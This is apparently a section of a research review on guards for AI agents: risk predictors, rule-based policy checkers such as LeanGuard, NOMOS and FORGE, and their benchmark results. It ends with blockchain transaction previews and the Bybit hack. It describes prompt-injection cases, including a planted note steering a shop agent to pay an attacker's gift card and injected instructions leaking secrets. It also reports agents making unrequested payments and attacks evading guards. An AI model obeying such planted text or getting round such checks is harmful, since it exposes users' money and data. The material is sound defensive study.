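Some of the household differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor there, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower in the advisory arrangement. The forecasts cannot have caused that drop, so other differences of this size may also be noise.

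Advice alone did little good. In the digital tasks, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe ranged from 0% to 20%. Qwen's safety score fell with advice whether the predictor was Qwen itself, Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Enforcement raised the score with all three, by 8.3 points when Qwen was its own predictor but only 3.7 with DeepSeek and 2.7 with Gemini.

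Enforcement raised average token use in the digital tasks 6.3-fold, from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task, because each check repeats the history and the policies, and each rejected action needs a replacement and another check. In the household tasks, token use roughly tripled.

### Accuracy, missed risks and longer horizons

A predictor can have high accuracy and still miss most risky actions. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 actions are risky. A predictor that identifies three of them and raises no false alarms is 93% accurate, but its recall, the share of risky actions it identifies, is only 30%. A predictor that labels every action safe would be 90% accurate, with a recall of zero.

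Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they tested seven predictors on recorded runs. Several were fairly accurate but had weak recall, especially in household tasks where the predictor received only general safety guidance or rules extracted from other examples. Some predictors with lower overall accuracy had steadier recall. These may be the better choice for a guard, because a guard has to catch the rare dangerous action.

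Recall also tended to fall when a predictor had to look beyond the current action, up to five actions ahead in the digital tasks and two in the household ones. In one example, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary and then publishes a version that contains personal details. To flag the danger while the agent is still inspecting the report, a predictor has to predict that the agent will publish the summary and fail to remove the details, both of which are hard to infer from the inspection alone.

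Each forecast was scored against one particular later action, so a predictor that forecast the disclosure one step too early received no credit for it. Such a forecast might still be useful in a guard that only has to detect whether harm lies ahead. The decline was uneven, with some predictors recovering at later steps.

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) hid part of each run from VANGUARD, a guard they had trained to forecast. When VANGUARD could use only the first quarter of a run, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 28.0% of cases across three benchmarks. This fell to 17.5% with half the run and 7.2% with all of it. Early warning is possible, but a guard misses much more when it has to judge from the first few steps.

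### What remains when the prediction is wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use a forecast's content by corrupting the forecasts in the enforced arrangement. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, damaged its key words, or reversed the whole assessment so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. In a separate test, they replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox.

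Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 when the explanation was unrelated text, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM also scored higher on safety and lower on completion when the explanation was missing, unrelated or damaged. Gemini scored lower on both. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not faithfully use the content of predictions.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the predictor's explanation mattered more for finishing the task than for safety. Every alteration except the reversal kept the predictor's verdict on whether an action was risky, so the guard could still block actions based on a genuine forecast. Those alterations therefore tested the value of the explanation. Its effect on finishing the task makes sense, because an agent told only that its action was rejected has to guess what to change.

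The reversed forecasts and the sandbox results are more informative. Each cell lists the safety score followed by the completion score in the digital tasks.

| Feedback to the guard | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
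| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The guard that acted on reversed forecasts produced the highest safety scores in the table, even though it should be dangerous. Most proposed actions are harmless, so it blocks most of what the agent tries, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. But inactivity cannot explain all of the safety gain with normal forecasts, because Qwen's safety rose by 8.3 points while its completion fell by only 1.2.

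Gemini's safety score was 10 points higher with sandbox results than with predictions, and its completion was slightly better. For Qwen and GLM, safety was about the same with either. This suggests that wrong forecasts were not the main problem, since sandbox results should otherwise have helped every model. A sandbox result covers one action, and the agent can still break a rule later. HarnessAudit also mainly penalises agents for using tools or information outside their limits, and these violations are often clear from the request itself. Caper gained most on tasks where a program hid the harm, which is where seeing the real effects should help most.

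An agent can still take an unsafe action after the guard has correctly predicted the danger, as happened in one of the household tests. The agent proposed to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, which the simulation did not allow. The agent then proposed to pour anyway. The strip was still on, but this time the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guard allowed the action. The run failed both the safety check and the task.

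Forecasts can also give false reassurance. In one digital task, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and submitted the report, but the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

### Weighing the favourable and unfavourable results

Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence that the content of a forecast can matter. Their guard, VANGUARD, writes a short summary of what is likely to happen and uses it to judge the run. Across three benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 43% of cases without a guard and 7.2% with VANGUARD. Removing the summary raised VANGUARD's figure to 12.3%, while supplying a summary of what really happened next lowered it to 5.2%. Better forecasts thus led to better decisions, although most of the protection remained without any forecast. Removing the summary also reduced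 the completion of harmless tasks on one benchmark from 68.0% to 55.7%.

This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings, because the two teams altered different parts of the process. Xiong and colleagues changed the information the guard received before its verdict, while Zhao and colleagues, in most of their tests, changed the information the agent received afterward. Together, the results suggest that a forecast is more useful to a guard that can block actions than to an agent that is free to interpret the forecast.

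Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found a similar weakness even when the forecasts were exact. They gave nine models a perfect copy of a game, navigation or robot environment to try out moves in. Average success fell for six of the models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for the other two. Requiring the models to use the copy made results worse, often because they kept replanning without making progress. The study measured task success, not safety. It used older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so current agents may handle foresight better.

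The studies also differ in training. VANGUARD learned from about 75,000 examples, and its training rewarded forecasts both for matching what happened next and for leading to correct verdicts. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded only one of these, the guard let through more harm and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. DreamGuard and SafeMCP also had specialised training. Zhao and colleagues' predictors worked from instructions in a prompt, much like SafePred. Their study is therefore good evidence against expecting a prompt alone to make a general-purpose model a reliable predictor, but weak evidence against trained guards.

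The favourable studies have their own bias, since each team tested a guard it had designed, mostly with older agents that misbehaved often. A guard can improve the score far more when the agent breaks the rules in nearly half its tasks, as GPT-4o did on WASP, than when the agent is careful. Many of the benchmarks also consist largely of planted instructions, which a guard can often recognise in the current step without predicting anything. SafetyDrift, where harm builds up gradually, comes closest to testing foresight, but DreamGuard's excellent result there comes from a few dozen runs similar to those it had trained on.

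## What does matching an action against written rules stop?

A guard that matches actions against written rules can stop only actions that somebody has already ruled out. It does not have to try out an action or predict its effects, so it is fast and always gives the same verdict for the same inputs.

This guard is useful because many tools enforce no policy of their own. An airline's cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists, then cancel it even if the fare rules forbid cancellation. *Reason Less, Verify More* examined such failures in an airline agent built on GPT-4o mini. In 78% of the failed tasks, no tool reported an error and the transcript showed a normal conversation and a completed request, but the database ended up wrong.

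### One tool call, from request to verdict

Sankar and colleagues trace the earlier gift-card example step by step through their guard, LeanGuard. A planted note tells a shop's agent to charge the price difference in an exchange to an attacker's gift card and claims that the customer has already agreed.

1. The agent sends an ordinary tool call, and the guard intercepts it before it reaches the shop's system.
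2. The guard takes a snapshot of the shop's database and consults its own log of earlier events. It looks up who owns the order, whether the order has arrived and which payment methods are on the account. It ignores the planted note, because text in a tool's output never counts as evidence.
3. It evaluates the rules. The exchange tool has a permit, the customer owns the order and the order has arrived. However, the log contains no confirmation, and the gift card is not on the account.
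4. It denies the call and sends the agent the names of the failed rules, with a hint to ask the customer.
5. If the customer confirms on a separate screen, the agent can try again. The confirmation covers only that exact exchange and works once. The guard logs the approved call before passing it on, so the agent cannot repeat it while the outcome is still unknown.

With this call's values filled in, the admission formula given earlier reads:

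(true) ∧ (true ∧ true ∧ false ∧ false) ∧ ¬(false) ∧ (no errors) = false

A single failed requirement is enough for a denial, however broad the permit.

Rules about the past use three operators:

- **PREVIOUS** is true if the latest relevant event had a certain property. A rule could use it to require that the agent's last step on an order was to read its status.
- **ONCE** is true if a matching event happened at any earlier point. It can require that the agent has looked up a reservation before cancelling it.
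- **SINCE** is true if a condition has held without a break since some earlier event. It could require that a customer has stayed logged in since an identity check.

A rule can limit each operator to events about the same customer, conversation or record, so that reading one order does not count as reading another. It can also set a time window, such as by requiring a confirmation within the last ten minutes.

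Unlike LeanGuard, the guard in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets a call go ahead if one of its checks crashes, so that a programming error cannot block legitimate work. Anyone who can make a check crash can therefore get past it, though the design may be reasonable for something like an airline's baggage fees.

### Forbidden calls and completed tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline, retail and telecom customers under a written policy. They ran five fairly small Qwen models on 278 tasks. Without a guard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs. About half broke a rule about the sequence of events, and most of the others conflicted with the record's current state.

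No forbidden call took effect with LeanGuard, because by design it passes on only the calls its rules allow. The agents' task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also gave reasons. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance, although success on retail tasks alone fell from 73.9% to 66.0%.

The figure of 33 is a minimum, because the team could not check afterwards whether customers had agreed to each change. Consent was very often missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested another rule-based guard on the same benchmark and did count missing confirmations. Its agent used a different model, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Without a guard, 66.3% of the agent's changes to airline records and 30.8% of its changes to retail records broke a rule. With the guard, these figures fell to 2.6% and 6.9%.

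The size of that improvement depends on how one reads the policy. The counts above assume that a customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the guard lowers the violation rates from 36.8% to 2.6% and from 13.6% to 5.3%, so most violations still disappear.

The guarded airline agent broke fewer rules and completed more tasks than the unguarded one (47.6% against 39.2%), although it made only a third as many changes (116 against 353). The share of runs that finished the task without breaking a rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

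Blocking an action can help an agent finish its task, because a forbidden change often ruins the result, while an agent that has been refused can still do the job properly. *Reason Less, Verify More* found the same effect with four small checks, which raised success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

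Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which tests whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the check handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it did so in at most one of 16. The check uses the booking record, so the customer's lie did not affect the result.

Similar checks brought no gains on eight retail tasks, where the shop's own tools already reject forbidden changes. An agent may also fail to recover after a check refuses its action. In one airline task, the agent kept triggering the same check and failed all five attempts.

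### The price of a read-only policy

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against deliberate attacks, using the DTap benchmark. A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the request itself, while an indirect attack puts it in something the agent reads. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

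The results for each setting show where that cost comes from. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed: no guard | With LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded: no guard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1 | 75.3 | 55.1 | 2.4 |
| Customer service | 71.1 | 29.0 | 72.4 | 7.2 |
| Travel | 66.6 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 0.0 |
| Finance | 86.7 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
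| Legal | 9.2 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Medical | 45.9 | 0.3 | 53.8 | 14.2 |
| File system | 22.2 | 3.0 | – | – |
| All | 53.1 | 12.5 | 57.9 | 5.9 |

The team had chosen a read-only policy, which let agents read public data and the customer's own records but not change anything. A travel agent under this policy cannot book a trip, so it fails every task that requires a booking. Telecom tasks rarely require changes, so the guard did not lower the success rate there.

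In total, 1,918 ordinary tasks succeeded without the guard but failed with it. The guard first intervened by blocking a patient registration in 992 of these tasks and by blocking some other unauthorised change in 810, which together account for 94% of the losses. A policy that permitted ordinary bookings and registrations would have avoided many of them.

The same policy also makes the guard look safer than it would be in practice, because an agent that cannot book anything cannot do so for an attacker. The zeros for travel, finance and legal work are weak evidence of how well LeanGuard would protect an agent with permission to act. The telecom results are better evidence, because the agent remained useful while direct attacks almost never succeeded.

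A fairer test keeps the guard the same and changes only the policy. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* with FORGE, a guard first circulated as PCAS. They tested a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. In every case, the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

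| Policy | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 83.7 |
| No important action once the agent has read untrusted text | 0.6 | 33.2 |
| The user must have asked for the action, and its target must come from an acceptable source | 0.9 | 62.5 |

The more precise policy nearly doubled the number of ordinary tasks completed, with almost no loss of security. The completion rate was still 21 percentage points lower than with no policy.

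Some of that loss may be unavoidable. Yu and colleagues also tested their guard on AgentDojo, where the loss on ordinary tasks ranged from 5 to 76 percentage points across settings. The loss is greatest where users ask an agent to act on names or accounts it finds in documents. If a user says "pay this bill", the agent has to get the account number from the bill. An attacker's account number also reaches the agent through a document, so a rule against paying accounts found in documents blocks both payments.

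### Three ways to write the rules

**By hand.** Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. This rule asks the user before the agent sends money to anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or prompt the model to reconsider. Checking the conditions takes less than three milliseconds.

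In a test with a simulated household robot, hand-written AgentSpec rules prevented every hazardous task, while success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which forbids pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 hazards. In a test with a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. Human reviewers judged 58 of those flagged harmless and let them run.

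Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The results are good evidence that the language can express useful rules, but they do not show that a rule-writer would have anticipated the same dangers.

**Over chains of cause and effect.** An email with a summary in it may be harmless or a serious leak, depending on what the agent read before writing it. FORGE therefore keeps a graph of events, with a link from each message or tool result to whatever may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Two of them read:

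```
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". Under the upper rule, an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event. The rule is recursive, so it follows influence through any number of steps. The lower rule blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted text and secret data. Cordon, the transaction system described earlier, traces information in a similar way.

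In a small test by Palumbo and colleagues, a planted instruction asked an agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent sent them in all five trials when its only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data. With FORGE, it sent them in none and still completed all five harmless email tasks. The guard itself took a median of less than a millisecond to reach a verdict.

The graph cannot show which inputs influenced a language model's message, so FORGE assumes that each message depends on everything in the model's conversation so far. This avoids missing real influences, but once an agent has read an untrusted document, all its later messages count as tainted, even those unrelated to the document.

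Most companies already have written policies, but translating them into rules by hand is slow. NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues, automates the work. It splits the policy document into clauses and asks a language model five times to propose rules for each one, choosing conditions from a fixed list. An ordinary program then repairs or discards rules that cannot work, and the system keeps those that appear in most of the five attempts. It produced 10 rules from 79 proposals for the airline policy, and 5 rules from 53 proposals for the retail policy.

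On airline tasks, agents succeeded 47.6% of the time with the compiled rules and 42.8% with 16 rules the team wrote by hand. The sample is too small to conclude that compiling is better, but it does not seem to be worse. The team also tried a guard in which a language model reads the conversation and judges each change. It achieved similar task success but made the average run 74% longer, whereas the compiled rules take a few microseconds per decision.

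### Rules that nobody wrote

Even with NOMOS in place, 40 changes to retail records broke the policy. Of these, 21 broke one of two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. One limits where a refund can go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 broke the rule on customer confirmation. NOMOS had written that rule but had not applied it to the tool for changing a customer's address, and that gap accounts for most of the 14.

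These omissions are easy to fix once someone notices them, but a gap in the policy itself is harder to fix. Yu and colleagues wrote a banking policy for AgentDojo that allows payments to anyone the user names or has paid before. Without a guard, 46.5% of attacks reached their goal. Under this policy none did, and the guard refused the attacker's call all 183 times the agent attempted it.

But in 8 of 288 runs under the standard attack, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone the user had paid before. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. Most of that came from a single case, in which the user had only asked a question and the agent sent four payments of $10,000. The guard applied its rules correctly in allowing these payments, because the recipients were in the transaction history. A rule requiring a request for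 each specific payment might block them, but the team has not tested one.

The benchmark did not count these payments as successful attacks, because the money did not go to the attacker. The user presumably would count them. A result of zero successful attacks in such a test means that none of the harms on the benchmark's list occurred, and the people who write the list can overlook the same things as the people who write the rules.

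### Mistakes in translation

A guard enforces its rules even when they are wrong. The retail policy in τ²-bench requires agents to identify the customer before doing anything else. NOMOS's language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer had been identified. No conversation could have moved past that step. For the airline, the model required the customer's approval for eight tools that only look up information or do calculations.

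NOMOS catches errors like these by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. When Yu and colleagues switched these checks off, 8 of the 14 airline rules produced and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A more powerful model made some of the same mistakes.

Other errors produce a rule that runs correctly but enforces the wrong condition. The telecom policy requires an agent to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Comparing the rule with the tool list can't reveal this error. The team found it by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests that agents had made in successful runs.

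Sometimes the test contains the same mistake as the rule. The airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows the customer to upgrade the cabin. NOMOS's rule blocked both. The hand-written rules that the team used to check NOMOS's decisions also blocked both, so the check counted every wrong refusal as correct. The team found the error only when it had another language model review the refusals against the full policy.

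When a mistake in a rule blocks legitimate work, users will probably complain, but a mistake that lets harm through is harder to notice. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one rule was written to check the recipient in a field that the tool did not have, so it never applied, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 runs. When NOMOS applied a broader rule to the right field, no attacks got through, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

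Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, and found that some were too narrow and others too broad. A rule on deleting sensitive files covered only the files in the examples o1 had seen. A rule on pouring liquids safely banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Wang and colleagues report 95.56% both as the rules' precision (the share of blocked actions that were really dangerous) and as the share of dangerous actions the rules blocked. These are different quantities, so it is unclear how good the rules were. o1 was also an early model, and current models may do better.

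People make such mistakes too. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes a check on baggage fees that blocked 42 calls, though only 2 of those calls were wrong. Its check on cancellations made no errors in 161 blocks. The same team wrote both checks from the same policy, which is a reason to measure each rule's accuracy separately before relying on it.

### Harm that the rules cannot describe

Under LeanGuard, 289 DTap attacks still succeeded. The agent changed no records in any of them, and in 158 it made no tool call that the guard allowed. The harm was in what the agent told the user. It misstated the amount of a bill, asked for passport or card details under a false pretext, or gave a distorted diagnosis. For customer-service and travel attacks that depend only on the reply, the guard reduced the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%. Five kinds of direct medical attack, including manipulated diagnoses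 and ignored allergies, still succeeded in 21% to 37% of cases. Excluding attacks whose tool calls FORGE had fully blocked, those that still succeeded against it on AgentDojo were also in the agent's final reply.

A guard could treat the reply as one more action and check it. Some rules would be simple, such as requiring the amount in a message to match the amount on the bill. But it is hard to write a database condition that detects whether a diagnosis ignores a patient's allergy. FORGE's rules can call a classifier model for such questions, but the guard is then no more reliable than that model's judgement.

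LeanGuard's rules depend on a description of what each tool can do, such as read one record or place one trade. No such description exists for a shell command, because it can do almost anything. LeanGuard stops every call whose effect it cannot determine. In the DTap tests it stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, of which 2,728 were shell commands. Another 835 were orders to trade shares at the market price, which LeanGuard could not check against a spending limit because they named no price.

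Refusing all such calls is safe and barely limits a customer-service agent. But a coding agent does most of its work through shell commands, so the same rule would make it nearly useless. This is the argument for running the command first and judging a report of its effects, as Caper does.

A tool's description can also be false. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) added hidden malicious code to real open-source tools without changing their descriptions. Rules that relied only on the descriptions would have accepted these tools. The team's rules instead used three sources: the description, a record of the tool's requests to the operating system, and the tool's effects in a mock run. These rules classified 88% of 16 tools correctly. Facts from the tools' source code exposed more dangerous behaviour but also led the rules to reject more harmless tools, because a tool with legitimate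 but powerful abilities can look much like a malicious one.

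## How reliable are previews of blockchain transactions?

A preview can correctly predict what a blockchain transaction will do and still fail to protect the person who approves it. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Transactions on a public blockchain such as Ethereum are easier to predict than most of the actions described so far, because anyone can copy the current ledger and run a transaction on the copy. No guard could do that with the servers that held PocketOS's database. But the user may sign a different transaction from the one in the preview, the ledger may change before the transaction runs, or the preview may leave out the effect that matters.

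Ethereum also stores programs, called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out according to their code. People use a blockchain through a wallet, an app or device that keeps a secret key and signs transactions with it. Each signature authorises one exact string of bytes. Once the network has executed a transaction, the user cannot reverse it.

### From bytes to a preview

When someone sends tokens on Ethereum, the data they sign begins with `a9059cbb`, followed by the recipient's address and the amount. Those eight characters stand for a function named `transfer` that takes an address and a number. Few people can read this data, and even those who can may not know what the transaction will do, because whoever writes a contract decides what its `transfer` function does. A function's name can be as misleading as the tool descriptions that Ravindran and Deochake altered. *Trust minimized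 transaction simulation using state proofs*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, uses the term "blind signing" for approving data that one cannot interpret.

Wallets deal with this by showing the predicted effect. MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* describes the feature in one popular wallet, which has it switched on by default. The process usually goes like this:

1. The wallet sends the unsigned transaction to a simulation service.
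2. The service runs it on a temporary copy of the blockchain's latest state. Tenderly, a company that sells such simulations, calls this copy a fork.
3. The service compares balances. In the format that MetaMask documents for developers, each token has a balance before the transaction, a balance after it and the difference.
4. The wallet shows the gains and losses, and the user signs or declines.

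Previewing a blockchain transaction is outcome simulation with an unusually good *M*, because the service can run the same contract code as the real network. Previews have still been wrong. In *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, Persson (2024) drew on two years of simulating users' transactions and named three causes: changes in state, randomness, and contracts that behave differently in a simulation.

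Previews catch some fraud that a careful user would miss. When attackers briefly compromised the website of Balancer, a reputable trading platform, simulations by the security company Blockaid flagged the harmful transactions, according to MetaMask. Users can still confirm a transaction despite a warning, however, and one success is weak evidence of how many harmful transactions get through. Most public evidence consists of individual incidents, and thefts attract more attention than successful warnings.

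A list of balance changes also misses approvals, which give a contract permission to take a user's tokens later. Granting an approval moves no tokens, so any loss comes only when somebody uses the permission. A good simulation service reports approvals separately, and some also report changes to a contract's stored data. The largest cryptocurrency theft in history depended on a change to stored data.

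### What each check would have shown at Bybit

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the transaction that made this possible. Bybit kept the money in a Safe wallet, a smart contract that acts only when enough authorised people have signed, in this case at least three. The signers were reviewing what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. The transaction they signed was a different one:

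```
to          0x9622…7242    a contract written by the thieves
value       0              no ETH moves
data        a9059cbb…      transfer(0xbDd0…9516, 0)
operation   1              delegatecall
```

ETH is Ethereum's own currency. The third line is formatted as a transfer of zero tokens. The fourth line made the transaction dangerous because it set the operation type to 1, a delegatecall. An ordinary call, type 0, runs another contract's code on that contract's own data, but a delegatecall runs it on the caller's data, so the thieves' code could change anything that Bybit's wallet had stored.

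A Safe wallet uses one contract to hold the money and another for the logic, including the rules about signatures. The first entry in the money-holding contract's storage, called slot 0, is the address of the logic contract. The thieves' `transfer` function only wrote the "recipient" address into slot 0. From then on the wallet ran the thieves' code, and they emptied it with further transactions.

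The verdicts in the next table are inferred from these published details, assuming that each check examined the transaction Bybit's staff actually signed.

| Check | What it would have shown | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Function name | `transfer`, the usual name for sending tokens | Allow |
| Rule on operation types | Type 1, although the company's usual transfers have type 0 | Block |
| Balance preview | No ETH or tokens leave the wallet | Allow, unless someone compares it with the intended transfer |
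| Full state comparison | Slot 0 now contains an unfamiliar address | Block, if the guard knows what slot 0 controls |

Checking the function name fails because the name was chosen to disguise what the function does. A rule that also required the target to be a known token contract would have blocked the transaction.

A guard can check the rule on operation types by reading one field of the transaction, without a simulation. But a strict ban can also block legitimate transactions. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had itself made a similar delegatecall in January for a legitimate transfer of tokens, which the ban would have stopped. The company could have avoided this false alarm by listing the few contracts that its wallet may call in this way.

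The balance preview would have been accurate, because this transaction moved no funds. A guard that looks only for large or suspicious payments would have allowed it. But the signers expected ETH to leave the wallet, so a preview showing no transfer should have made them stop. Caper's approver makes the same comparison between effect and request for shell commands.

A full state comparison comes closest to revealing the theft itself. But legitimate transactions also change stored entries, such as the counter that prevents signatures from being reused. The guard would therefore need an invariant about the wallet, a condition that must always hold, such as "slot 0 does not change except in an announced upgrade". Without it, a reader might see one unexplained number replace another and approve the change.

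A one-line rule against delegatecall, written in advance, would have worked here as well as the most thorough simulation, and with less work. The feature was already known to be dangerous, and Bybit rarely needed it. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler contract, limited to the kinds of transfers Bybit made, would have removed the feature and made the signing requests easier to read.

### A correct preview of the wrong transaction

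The assumption behind the table did not hold. The thieves controlled the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions, so a simulation based on that page would probably have previewed the harmless transfer and shown no problem.

Radiant Capital, a decentralised finance project, had lost about $50 million in a similar way on October 16, 2024. In a statement quoted by The Record, the company said that it had simulated transactions in Tenderly, verified the data and followed standard procedures at every step. SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers* quotes Radiant as saying that the simulations showed "no obvious discrepancies". The developers' screens displayed harmless transactions while their devices signed malicious ones.

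Those simulations may have been accurate about the transactions on the screen. Radiant had an interest in describing the attack as impossible to detect, so its account is weak evidence about how careful the developers were. The account does explain why a better simulator would not have helped, because the fault was in the input. The thieves later also withdrew money from users' own accounts through approvals the users had left open.

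The remedy is to bind the check to the exact bytes that the user signs. If the guard examines a transaction *a* and the device signs *a*′, the signature should go ahead only if

hash(*a*) = hash(*a*′)

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. A change to any part of the data almost certainly produces a different hash, so matching hashes mean that the transactions are the same. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends computing the hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the one on the signing device. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines.

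A matching hash proves only that the transaction is the same, so someone must also examine the transaction on the separate computer. If the signers copied a harmful transaction there and checked only the hash, the two values would still match.

The check also has to happen before anyone signs. At Bybit the thieves submitted the signed transaction to the network themselves, because the wallet accepted it from any sender once it had enough signatures. A guard that inspected only the transactions the company sent to the network would have missed this one. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. Such a service would have to run while the company is still collecting signatures or inside the wallet's own code.

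Safe has since added a narrower form of binding, in which its server rejects a proposed transaction if the hash and signature do not match the details. Trail of Bits also proposes making each signature valid only for one version of the code that a delegatecall would run.

### Displays that the signer can trust and read

An independent screen helps only if the user can understand what it shows. Many people who handle large sums sign transactions with a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the signing key off the computer. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, notes that the hardware wallets at Bybit would have shown different details from the web page, but that raw transaction data is hard to interpret on such a screen.

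Some hardware wallets support EIP-712, a standard for presenting a message as labelled fields instead of an unreadable hash. Rivas and colleagues compared how one such display would have presented the original and the altered transactions. It would have shown the operation type as 0 for the original and 1 for the altered version. But the standard does not decode a function call inside another one, so the inner call, which was the part that mattered, would still have appeared as a long string of characters. A signer who did not know what operation 1 meant could easily have approved the altered transaction.

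A group of wallet makers, security companies and the Ethereum Foundation launched a more ambitious standard in May 2026. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that contributors use a shared format to describe what a contract's functions do, and place the descriptions in a public registry. Independent reviewers vouch for the descriptions' accuracy. Each wallet decides which reviewers to trust and turns the description into readable text for the user. The descriptions are separate from the contracts, so they can also cover contracts that already exist.

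This makes the approval more like a conformance check. The text describes what reviewers believe a function does, whereas a simulation shows what it did in one run. A wrong description would mislead every user whose wallet relied on it. The thieves' contract at Bybit would presumably have had no reviewed description, so a wallet could have warned that the contract was unrecognised. Whether users would heed that warning depends on how often it appears for harmless contracts, and therefore on how many contracts the registry covers.

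### Proof that the simulation used real data

Most wallets send the transaction to an outside service for simulation, and that service may rely on another company for the blockchain's current data. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* gives the example of a man who believes he is donating 50,000 USDC tokens (about $50,000) to a charity. A compromised service returns a preview of the donation, but the transaction would send his whole balance to a thief. A hardware wallet could confirm which bytes he signed, but not whether the preview described them correctly.

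The proposal is for the wallet to run the simulation itself, on data that it has verified. The data is small enough to check because a blockchain summarises its entire state in one hash, the state root. In simplified form, with only four balances *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* and a hash function *h*, the root is

*h*( *h*(*h*(*A*), *h*(*B*)), *h*(*h*(*C*), *h*(*D*)) )

To prove the value of *A*, a provider sends *A* with *h*(*B*) and *h*(*h*(*C*), *h*(*D*)). The wallet computes the root from these and compares it with the real root. If the provider has altered *A*, the two roots will differ. Each doubling of the number of balances adds only one hash to the proof, so a wallet could check one balance among a million with about 20 hashes. Ethereum's structure is more complicated but works on the same principle.

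The wallet first asks a provider which accounts and stored values the transaction will use. It then requests the state root from several independent providers and stops if one disagrees. Next it checks a proof for every value, and finally it runs the transaction on the user's own device. An attacker would have to control all of these providers to deceive the wallet about the root. However, the simulation also stops if any provider is offline.

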